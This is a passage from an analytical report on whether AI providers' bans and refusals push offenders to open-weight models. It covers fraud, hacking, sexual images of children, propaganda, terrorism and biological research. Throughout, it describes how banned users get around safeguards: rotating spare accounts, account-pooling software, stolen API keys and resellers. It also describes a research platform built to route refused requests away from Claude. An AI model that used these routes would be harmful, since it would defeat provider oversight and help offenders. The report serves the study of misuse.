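Each source also leaves out certain people. Forum researchers see only those who post, and someone whose method works has good reason not to share it. OpenAI sees only the people it catches. Talos saw only people who used AI programming tools and failed to protect their logs. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left a short log with nothing worth reporting, so the longer logs would overrepresent people who got past refusals.

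These sources would not include offenders who download a model, tell nobody and make no mistakes, which makes tool switching look rarer than it is. They would also leave out offenders who quietly give up, which makes switching look more common than it is. There is no way to tell which effect is larger.

### How each type of offender is likely to respond

The table gives a judgement about each type of offender. These types overlap, since a scam centre can employ skilled programmers and a state can hire a private company.

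| Type of offender | Likely response to a block | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Keep trying the same model, go back to ready-made scripts or give up; some try an open-weight model and get little from it | Forum discussions read by Hughes and colleagues; the attacker with the hijacked televisions in Talos's logs | Moderate that blocks cause friction; low on how many give up |
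| Skilled criminals | Move the refused task to an uncensored model and keep a closed model for other work | The Telegram hacker in Talos's logs; preferences described by Dupont and colleagues and ReliaQuest | High that some switch; low on how many |
| Organised groups | Try to return to a closed model, and use other models for particular tasks | Scam centres and the Stop News operation, described by OpenAI | Moderate that many try to return; low on how many also use open-weight models |
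| State operators | Carry on with other tools already available to them, but still use closed models when convenient | The campaign against Japan's prime minister, described by OpenAI; the two groups that chose ChatGPT, described by OpenAI | Moderate that a block won't stop a campaign; low on which tool replaces the closed model |

Skill seems to make it easier for cybercriminals to switch to a different model, as the Telegram hacker did, while organisation seems to make it easier to get new accounts. Organised groups also seem to have more routine tasks, for which a closed model is convenient and unlikely to refuse. So they could be the most able to run an open-weight model and still be slow to adopt one, as long as they can regain access to closed models.

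The evidence about the state operators comes entirely from OpenAI and mostly concerns China. Operators in a country without strong AI developers could also download Chinese or American open-weight models, but these cases provide little evidence of whether they do.

### Why nobody can calculate a displacement rate

The displacement rate for open-weight models is the share of blocked offenders who switch to one because of the block. Calculating it requires knowing how many offenders the provider blocked and what each of them did next, but a provider usually can't see what people do after it bans them.

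Suppose a provider bans 1,000 offenders and later recognises 200 of them on new accounts. The other 800 might have given up, moved to a rival company, returned unnoticed or downloaded an open-weight model. Anywhere from none to all of those 800 could have downloaded one. The total could even exceed 800, because some of the 200 who came back might also be running a downloaded model.

Sharing information between companies allowed OpenAI to recognise the A2Z group in Anthropic's report. It could expose more moves between closed models, but not what someone does with a model on a private computer. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters in 2025 that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how offenders use any one model when they combine several.

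The other sources don't supply the missing information. Forum researchers don't know which of the people who praise open-weight models have been blocked, or whether they would have preferred those models anyway. Talos describes one clear switch, by the Telegram hacker, but doesn't say how many offenders in its logs were refused, so we can't tell how common such switches are after a refusal.

Refusals would be even harder to use as a starting point than bans, because one offender can receive dozens in a day and many refusals go to people with no criminal purpose. The number of refusals would therefore be a poor estimate of how many offenders a safeguard had blocked.

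Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers interview members of these communities. Bennett and Wright asked burglars what they did after a setback, and similar interviews with people banned by AI companies could produce a first estimate. The estimate would probably be rough, because the easiest offenders to find would be those who had been arrested or had given up crime, while those who had moved to a private model would have the most reason to refuse an interview.

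## Do banned users leave closed models or come back another way?

Many banned users come back to closed models. Offenders open extra accounts, steal other people's access or buy it from resellers, either after a ban or in advance in case they are banned. Nobody knows what share of banned users do this. As long as getting back in is easy, offenders have less reason to try an open-weight model, which may partly explain why clear cases of switching tools are so rare.

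### Spare accounts, stolen keys and resellers

The simplest way for a banned user to return is to open a new account. One person in Bangladesh who used Claude to write fake political news rotated through 29 accounts, so losing one would barely have slowed the work. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but expects the operator to open more.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who automate their return after a ban. One group linked to China tried to use software that supplies replacements for banned accounts by opening premium accounts and immediately cancelling them. Another, which has attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If one company banned its share, the group could continue with the rest. Google describes this kind of access as industrial in scale but doesn't say how many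 accounts are involved.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 public projects that turn free access to chatbots into a service that other programs can use, usually against the provider's terms. Developers created 93% of them in 2026, but growth may have been slower than this suggests, because older projects could have disappeared before the researchers searched. The projects contained 1,588 separate routes to a model, and 19% of these could choose among several accounts or rotate through them. Many users of this software are probably hobbyists saving money.

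Some attackers use Claude through stolen access keys. A company that builds Claude into its own software gets a key, which its programs send with every request. Anyone who steals the key can use Claude at the company's expense. In spring 2026, a French-speaking political hacker used only stolen keys to attack European parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain.

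Anthropic doesn't say that it had banned any of these people before, so neither case is clearly an example of a banned user coming back. The cases do show how long a banned user might be able to keep using a model with a stolen key.

A banned user can also pay a reseller, who passes customers' requests to a closed model through the reseller's own accounts. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operator logged in through connections shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers on criminal forums who offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Two of the sellers attracted interest quickly despite being new there.

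### What it costs to get back in

Resold access is often cheaper than official access. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. Ten charged less than the official price, and one of those charged half. The researchers mostly chose resellers with English websites that took cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15, so prices on criminal forums may differ.

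Other reports describe similar or larger discounts. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a criminal marketplace that sells hijacked access at 40% to 60% off. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that the researcher Zilan Qian found Claude access in China for as little as a tenth of the official price. Sellers can charge so little partly because they steal access or, as Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* explains, exploit free trials.

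Resellers may also supply something other than what the customer ordered. Wu and colleagues put the same questions to resellers and to the official services. Seven of the ten cheap resellers did measurably worse than the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The worst got 41% of the Opus questions right, while the official model got all of them. The sample was small, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A low score also doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, because altered instructions can lower scores too. Some resellers also reported thousands more tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, than the official service counted for the same request. Account balances confirmed that at least one of them charged customers for the extra tokens.

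In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from each of three resellers to identify what the resellers were really supplying. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled a small open-weight model from the GLM family. The method was right 96% of the time on known models, so most of these mismatches are probably real. A banned user can therefore pay to regain access to a closed model and unknowingly get an open-weight one.

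A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but sent customers' requests to a different model. According to Anthropic, its software also stole customers' Claude login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Ways back in are also unreliable. A stolen key stops working when its owner notices the theft and replaces it. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 4 had closed by the time they finished writing. When Wu and colleagues tested resellers, one disabled three of their keys after the model refused a question on safety grounds. The researchers don't know why, but a reseller has good reason to drop customers who might get its accounts banned.

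When banned users return, investigators also get another chance to learn what they are doing. When the operator of the biology platform described earlier came back, Anthropic learned from the new activity that the virus research had gone beyond a grant proposal. It would not have seen that activity if the operator had moved everything to a downloaded model. But if a ban pushes someone from a paid account to a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill.

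### Does paying or stealing prove that closed models are better?

Open-weight models are free to download, so an offender who pays, steals or takes risks to use a closed one must be getting something extra from it. This is a reasonable inference, but it is easy to overstate, because running an open-weight model isn't free. An offender should prefer re-entry when:

value of closed model − cost of re-entry > value of open-weight model − cost of running it

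Suppose resold access costs a fraudster $200 a month, including the risk of being cheated, and running a similar open-weight model would cost $500 in equipment and time. The fraudster might choose resold access only because it is cheaper, so the choice doesn't show that they think the closed model is better. If the open-weight model cost only $50 to run, the same choice would mean the closed model was worth at least $150 a month more to them.

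Actual prices could support either conclusion. For the long attacks in the British hacking tests described earlier, Claude Opus at half price would cost slightly less than GLM-5.2, so someone who bought it might have chosen it for the price. But even at a tenth of the official price, Opus would cost about seven times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a buyer who knew about both would have to want something V4-Pro lacked. Theft is weaker evidence, because a hacker who is already breaking into companies takes on little extra risk by using a key found along the way.

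Many people want someone else's computers to run the model. More than half of the projects that Hou and colleagues studied used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. Of the first 76 projects they identified, 13 used DeepSeek's website and only 2 used Claude's. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so people who use its website this way can't be looking for an ability that only closed models have.

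Convenience also matters, because someone who can't install a model may pay for one that works immediately. Sophos found forum members asking one another for help with basic setup. Not all buyers are criminals. Zhang and colleagues traced the use of resellers in 187 academic papers, most of them by researchers in places, such as China, where the official services are restricted.

The best evidence that some offenders want more capable models comes from a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to attack hotel booking and financial companies. The group stole working keys to several companies' models from an AI vendor, and the keys gave it all the free computing and convenience it needed. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, none of which worked. The group may have hoped to sell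 access, but that would only have worked if other people wanted the better model.

Companies that make open-weight models have also used deception to get access to closed ones. In ten days, Moonshot AI secretly sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic. Moonshot wanted at least some of the answers as training material, so it wasn't using Claude only because Claude was better than its own Kimi models. This meant that people who chose Kimi to avoid American monitoring could have their requests sent to an American company anyway. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data to what they thought was Kimi, and the data went to Anthropic.

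So the inference is fairly strong for a few skilled groups but weak for the typical buyer of cheap access. It also doesn't cover offenders who left closed models for good, since providers can study only those who come back.

### Why Anthropic found no hacking on its strongest models

Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily guarded models. All the hacking it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company points to the stronger models' safeguards as the reason, and Zhipu's retreat from Fable, mentioned earlier, partly supports that explanation.

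But there are other possible explanations. The general public can't use Mythos 5, and Anthropic launched Fable partway through the period, so offenders had fewer chances to misuse either model. Offenders may not have needed a stronger model, since the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates broke into many organisations without one. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. The hacktivist used Claude for a month on stolen keys, which shows that misuse can continue for weeks before anyone stops it, and people who get past the strongest safeguards may be better than most at hiding what they do.

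Even if Fable's safeguards were the main reason, they may have moved hackers to Opus rather than stopping them. Opus would then be like the older cars without steering locks, and the safeguards would have reduced harm only to the extent that Opus was less useful for hacking than Fable.

Anthropic could measure how many users move from Fable to Opus after being blocked, though not how many move to a downloaded model. It could count the accounts whose hacking requests it blocked on Fable, then check how many of them tried the same thing on Opus. It has not published those numbers.

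### What would happen if getting back in became harder?

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Checks like this make spare accounts more expensive, which would probably put off casual offenders, much as losing PayPal put off many booter customers. Professionals can get around them. The group that hunted for the unreleased Claude model had already used automation to get through identity checks on financial and shopping sites. It had also tricked people into completing checks and then taken over their verified sessions. A stolen access key can be even simpler to use, because its owner has already passed any checks.

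Companies can also limit their strongest models to users they have vetted. Anthropic now thinks this is the only safe way to offer advanced help with biology, because automatic filters can't reliably distinguish a drug researcher from someone developing a poison. Vetting leaves fewer accounts to steal but makes each one a more valuable target. Criminals already attack the outside firms that have early or special access to models.

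If AI companies shared information, banned users would find it harder to move between them. A tip from OpenAI about banned users who had returned to its service led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda operation on Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers look for the network traffic that account-pooling software produces. If several companies acted on the same signs at once, a hacker could lose a whole pool of accounts instead of a third of it.

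All of these measures would make open-weight models more attractive. Sophos found a forum member promoting a free hacking assistant that runs on the user's own computer and needs no key or subscription. Today's rate of tool switching, even if someone could measure it, would therefore poorly predict how many users would switch once re-entry became difficult.

Suppose a company bans 100 offenders, of whom 60 return, 10 switch to open-weight models and 30 stop. Better checks then keep out 50 of the 60 who returned. If 20 of those 50 switch and 30 stop, the number who have switched triples from 10 to 30, but the number still offending falls from 70 to 40. If all 50 switch, 70 are still offending, and the company can no longer see what 50 of them are doing.

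## Does the answer change for sexual images, propaganda, terrorism and biological weapons?

Most of the evidence so far concerns fraud and hacking. For other harms, the effect of monitoring depends on how good the open-weight substitute is, who the offenders are and how much damage one success does. Safeguards on mainstream services probably prevent many of the sexual images that casual users would make, but few of those made by committed offenders, who already run open models at home. Banning a propaganda team usually makes little difference, because hardly anyone sees its posts whichever model writes them. Nearly all the danger from biological weapons comes from a handful of people, so what most blocked users do hardly matters.

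The table gives a rough judgement of each harm.

| Harm | Open-weight substitute | Offenders | Damage from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Very close, and already in use | A committed minority and many casual users | Serious for the victim, and repeated whenever the image spreads |
| Propaganda | Very close for text | Governments, state media, hired firms and activists | Usually small |
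| Terrorism | Close for general planning | Individuals and small groups | Deaths, sometimes many |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Very few people with the skill and the intent | Possibly catastrophic |

### Sexual images of children

Many people who make sexual images of children with AI started with an open-weight model, rather than turning to one after a ban as a fraudster might. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image generators in 2021 and 2022 as a turning point, because people could misuse them with or without technical skill. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and works to remove images of child abuse, identified more than 20,000 suspected AI-made images on one dark-web forum.

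The news site TechInformed reported that year on the foundation's research, which found that offenders overwhelmingly favoured one open-source program. One offender advised others to run it on their own computers because online versions would not produce what they wanted. The safeguards on online services had apparently kept these people off those services without preventing them from making the images elsewhere, where a company that monitors only its own closed image generator can't detect or ban them.

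Some offenders complained that a newer version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, made sexual images harder to produce. Developers can therefore make later releases harder to misuse, but anyone who kept an older version can still use it. The foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* reported that, a year later, free open-source software still seemed to be behind many of the fake abuse videos that analysts saw.

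Offenders can also adapt an open image model by training a small add-on file for it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) warns that people can make these files on ordinary home computers, share them easily and use them offline. One skilled offender can therefore supply many unskilled ones. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark-web forum. Some produced likenesses of real children, including known victims of abuse, and each of these can produce an unlimited number of new images of the same child.

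In 2025 the foundation confirmed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of them fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. The total grew by only 14%, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The number of images then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

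The figures count what analysts found and assessed, so the discovery of a single large forum may cause swings like these. The totals also don't show which models made the images. But they suggest that years of safeguards on closed models have not stopped the material from spreading, as we would expect if its most committed makers were using open models all along.

### What Grok's weak safeguards revealed about casual users

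Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave casual users an easier option. In early 2026 many people used it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. Some of the pictures showed children. X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and later said it would block such edits.

Open image models had been able to make such pictures for years, and so had "nudify" apps, which exist for that purpose. Yet many people joined in once they could do it by typing a sentence into an app they already had open. This suggests that the safeguards on other mainstream chatbots had been preventing abuse by casual users, and not just moving it to open models.

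The episode isn't a clean test, because nobody knows how many of Grok's users had previously used nudify apps. Unlike a private model, Grok also let users post the altered picture directly beneath the victim's own photograph, and public humiliation was probably the aim for some of them.

It is harder to tell what happened after X tightened its rules, because no published count shows how many of the same users moved to other tools. The nearest figures come from Report Remove, a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which children believed the picture had been faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

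That increase can't show whether Grok's users moved elsewhere. The six-month total includes the weeks when Grok's safeguards were weakest, and some of the pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software. The foundation's count of AI-made images has the same problem with dates. Monthly figures for each tool would be much more informative. If reports fell after the restrictions and stayed down, that would suggest many casual users had stopped. If reports fell but pictures from nudify apps then increased, that would suggest users had moved to those apps.

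Casual users are more likely to follow committed offenders if someone makes the tools easy to use. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that this is already happening, since people with no technical skill can now produce abusive images with a single app. But the authorities can shut down an app that depends on its maker's servers, just as they can shut down a booter.

For casual abuse of this kind, the share of people who switch to another tool is a useful measure of how much harm continues. Each picture of a real person harms that person, so if a safeguard stops half of the users and the rest carry on as before, it spares roughly half of the victims. This calculation would be misleading for a forum where one person's adapted model supplies hundreds of others, because that person could be responsible for most of the harm.

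### Propaganda that few people see

AI companies keep catching propagandists on closed models, even though propagandists should find it easy to switch. Open-weight models write well enough for most propaganda, and many propagandists have backing from a government or a paying client. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. The people running the Iranian operations used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to get around a block on their country.

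Russian operators also used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). They wrote posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose "sovereignty index" presented Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators had little need for an open-weight model to fill the site, because they could copy respectable-looking text.

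The companies would not see propagandists who had left, but their reports suggest a reason for staying. Once an operation has built its daily work around one model, moving everything to another takes time, even if both write equally well. Many of the operators used the models for much more than writing posts. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a system that managed about a thousand fake accounts and sorted Malaysian voters by constituency. A Russian-speaking operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts that required political loyalty, and then to score the staff.

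The companies rate many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six and measures how far material spreads.

| Category | Reach | Operations that used Claude | Operations that used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no sign of spreading | 1 (Kenyan political posts) | 2 (Chinese campaigns about American data centres and tariffs) |
| Two | Several platforms, but little beyond the operation's own outlets | 3 (a French advertising agency, the Malaysian election system, an exiled Iranian opposition group) | None |
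| Three | Several communities on several platforms | 3 (Iranian state bodies, Bangladeshi fake news, a campaign for the United Arab Emirates) | 2 (the pro-Russian Rybar network, the Burke Institute) |
| Four | Mainstream media | 1 (the Central African radio station) | 2 (a campaign about a court case in Argentina, articles on African news sites) |
| Five and Six | Broader public attention or effects on policy | None | None |

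The table covers the operations rated in Anthropic's September report and in OpenAI's reports from February, June and August 2026. The companies rated operations they had disrupted themselves, in some cases before the operation had time to find an audience. The scale also measures reach, not whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the most successful operations relied mainly on something an AI model can't supply, such as a radio station or an editor willing to publish an article.

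OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Rybar who asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven posts. Investigators later found six of them on X, each on a different account. One received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts in response to the same request, so account size explains the difference much better than writing quality does.

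More text doesn't guarantee more readers either. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little response. The agency would probably have lost very few readers if a ban had forced it to use a slightly worse open-weight model. By the same reasoning, a ban that stopped the articles altogether would have prevented little harm.

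Monitoring propagandists may be more useful for learning about their operations than for stopping them with bans. Anthropic can sometimes see people planning an operation before its posts reach social media. In the Russian case, OpenAI started from a few AI-written posts and uncovered the website and Telegram channels behind them. Investigators would lose leads like these if the operators moved to a private model.

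A small audience is less reassuring when an operation targets particular people. The operation linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent impersonate a real activist on Telegram and talk to his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. It also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. If the Iranian authorities obtained such a profile, someone could be imprisoned because of it, even if few people had read the group's posts.

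A refusal can also make a difference in these cases. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but it was less likely to get a particular person arrested. The operator could still have added the names by hand, so the refusal offered only limited protection.

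### How readily AI models help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorist use of technology, ran a pilot benchmark in 2026 to measure how readily AI models help with attacks and other terrorist activity. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models (23 open-weight and 4 closed). The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse it had identified. Each question had three versions, one in which the user stated a harmful purpose, one in which they gave no particular purpose and one in which they claimed to be a researcher.

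The test was easy for the models to pass. Each question was a single text message, and the testers did not rephrase it or argue after a refusal. To decide whether an answer gave meaningful help, they compared it with what a competent person could have gathered from public sources in about the same time.

Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help. The models refused outright 57% of the time, but in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. They complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as planning and avoiding detection.

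Most of the models were open-weight, so the overall figure is little evidence about closed models. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so the results don't divide neatly between the two kinds. The two uncensored models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

As with the fraud tests, the average understates the help available to someone who tries several models. Improving a closed model's refusals will not keep a terrorist from getting information that an uncensored model provides, but it may still stop a person who asks only the chatbot on their phone. Even someone who gets a helpful answer still has to obtain materials, avoid mistakes and go through with the attack.

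Terrorists may be slow to adopt new software. Sceptics point out that they have usually preferred cheap, simple and reliable tools, and argue that AI will save them effort without giving them new powers. That preference gives good reason to doubt that many will rent data-centre chips to run a huge model, but it is weaker evidence that they will avoid a small uncensored model, which is now cheap and fairly simple to use.

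Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't show that AI caused the deaths, since some attackers could have found what they needed with a search engine. But the variety of tools suggests that someone blocked by one company would have plenty of others to try.

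For terrorism, the number of accounts closed is a particularly poor measure of the harm prevented, because a thousand bans might stop nobody who would have attacked, while a single ban might save several lives. Much depends on what the provider does with the information. If a lone attacker describes a plan to a closed model, the provider has a chance to alert the police. If the model only refuses and the attacker moves to a private one, the provider loses that chance.

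### Why averages mislead for biological weapons

The share of blocked users who switch to another tool is a useful measure for fraud, because there are many fraudsters and no single one accounts for most of the losses. It is much less useful for biological weapons, where one person could cause an epidemic.

Suppose a company blocks 1,000 people who ask a closed model for help with dangerous biology. Of these, 999 are curious or incapable, and they give up. The remaining person is a trained scientist who wants to cause an epidemic and switches to an open-weight model. The displacement rate is only 0.1%. But if the open-weight model is just as helpful, the block has prevented almost none of the danger, because the other 999 were never going to cause an epidemic.

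Now suppose that the open-weight model is less helpful. With the closed model, the scientist would have had a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. With the open-weight model, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The displacement rate is still 0.1%, but this time the block halves the expected number of deaths (the chance of success multiplied by the number killed), from 200 to 100. In both cases, the benefit of the block depends on how much the change of model reduces the scientist's chance of success.

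That is very hard to measure. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were far from being able to give a skilled person meaningful help with dangerous research. It says it can no longer be sure of this for its newest models. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on general work, so the best of them have probably overtaken Sonnet 4.5 in overall ability. They may still be weaker at biology, just as they are further behind at hacking than general tests suggest.

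The terrorism pilot provides some evidence about open-weight models, but it doesn't settle the matter because it grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones and with explosives. In that group, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. Some of those instructions concerned explosives, so a model could have done badly on this part of the test without offering any help with biological weapons.

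Anthropic's cases show how skilled users respond to safeguards, although none of the scientists involved is known to have meant harm. The biology platform described earlier rerouted requests to more permissive models, and its developer built an automatic test to check that requests Claude would normally reject didn't go to Claude. If the system worked as intended, nearly all such requests would go to the more permissive models without the scientists having to do anything.

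Other scientists had less need for a substitute. One used Claude Opus 5, through a reseller, to draft an entire grant application about poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic's filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The filters hardly interfered in two other cases, which involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to restrict new research that could also lead to medicines.

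Investigators can also look at who is asking. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Even with access to the conversations, Anthropic often found it difficult to tell what the work was for.

Blocking may work better against novices, who need a model to explain each step and correct their mistakes. A novice who switches to a weaker model gets worse guidance and still lacks a laboratory, materials and practical experience. But if an uncensored model became good enough to make up for much of that missing experience, the number of people able to cause an epidemic could grow quickly. The danger would then depend on the most capable model anyone had released, even if hardly anyone used it.

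## Can monitoring reduce harm beyond the models it covers?

A ban covers only one company's models, but monitoring can also protect people from offenders who use other tools. The clearest benefit is that a provider that catches a criminal can warn victims and alert other companies. Offenders who fear getting caught on one AI service may also fear it on others, though probably not when they run a model on their own computer. But monitoring can also drive offenders to tools where they are harder to detect, and the refusals that come with it have pushed some security workers towards open-weight models. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects.

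### Why offenders might hold back where nobody is watching

Clarke and Weisburd identify two processes, deterrence and discouragement, that can spread the benefits of crime prevention. Deterred offenders fear getting caught and overestimate how far a measure reaches. Discouraged offenders decide that a crime now takes too much effort for the reward, even if the risk hasn't changed.

Caller-ID, a device that shows the number of an incoming call, is one example of deterrence. After phone companies introduced it in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1% to 2% of customers had the device. The fall would probably have been tiny if callers had avoided only those customers, but they couldn't tell who had the device, so every call carried some risk of revealing their number.

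Arrests can make such a threat more believable. When an English university put cameras in its car parks, security guards used them to make six arrests in the first few months. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in a year, and fell just as much in the one car park that the cameras didn't cover.

Deterrence can spread among AI users only if offenders are unsure which tools are monitored and fear the consequences. A fraudster can't easily find out whether a rival chatbot or a company that hosts open-weight models checks its customers' requests. But someone who runs a model at home knows that no provider is watching, like an obscene caller who can check for Caller-ID before dialling. A ban is also much less frightening than an arrest. Some of the forum members described earlier believed that AI companies cooperate with the police, but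 that belief made private models more attractive to them.

Discouraging offenders can protect even targets that a measure doesn't cover. On a British housing estate, burglars often stole cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced these with billed meters, but only in homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding cash. The project included other measures, so replacing the meters may not explain the entire drop.

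The equivalent for AI would be offenders deciding that AI tools in general aren't worth the trouble. Someone who spends a week trying to get past ChatGPT's refusals and then finds a downloaded model slow and unreliable might well give up on both. But if the downloaded model works right away, the refusals won't discourage them for long. This effect will probably weaken as open-weight models improve.

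Both processes depend on what offenders believe. *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention* argues that crime often falls before a measure starts, because people have heard that it is coming. Publicity can therefore produce part of the reduction. The bus operator described earlier, for example, publicised its cameras by taking one of its camera buses round local schools. But some crackdowns on drunk driving lost their effect once drivers learned that the risk of being caught was smaller than they had thought. AI users can easily test that risk by sending a few harmful requests from a spare account and waiting to see whether anything happens.

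### What companies do with the information

Monitoring an AI model can reveal whom an offender is attacking and how, and that information remains useful even if the offender switches to another model.

Monitoring can help victims protect themselves from hackers who use other models. Anthropic found accounts belonging to suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. The hackers had broken into a software company and taken data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They had also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a program into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims, government authorities and other companies. Once an organisation cancels its stolen tokens, the hackers can't use them, whichever model they have. However, some of the group's break-ins took only two or three hours, so a warning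 may come too late to save the data and only prevent later attacks.

Other companies can sometimes do more to reduce harm than the AI provider can. For the fake dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of app packages, which let anyone search for the operation or block it. It also notified the other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and told Apple and Google how the apps hid some of their features during app store review. Apple and Google can stop people from downloading the apps, which would protect victims even if the studio replaced every AI model. Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

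AI companies also get information from outside. Anthropic found the propaganda operation at the Central African radio station after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The Kenyan operation mentioned earlier is the clearest case of one AI company's monitoring leading to a ban by another, but its posts had failed to reach any real audience, so the ban can't have prevented much harm.

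Technical indicators can go out of date quickly. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. Publishing a description of one version would barely slow such a group. Details of how the group reaches its victims may stay useful for longer. It had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and if those companies fixed their systems, it would have to find another way to reach the same guests.

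Anthropic has also passed information to governments, including about an Iranian user who was compiling handbooks on American naval movements. It doesn't report that this led to any arrests. Some investigations may still be secret, and many of the suspects live in countries that are unlikely to extradite them.

### What 832 banned accounts revealed

A provider can learn about attackers' techniques by studying many cases together. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to identify attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

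Hackers mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic used the results to improve its detection of the riskiest behaviour, and it says it regularly shares such findings with governments and other companies. Some of the findings also appeared in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, where security teams with no connection to Anthropic could use them.

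Much of the activity was preparation, so monitoring could catch hackers before they have any victims. But a hacker who has already finished a piece of malware keeps it after a ban.

The study doesn't measure whether any of this reduced harm. Its risk score gives up to 35 points for the hacker's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. An account can therefore score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues chose to add these points together because they wanted to rank which hackers deserve attention rather than predict which attacks will succeed.

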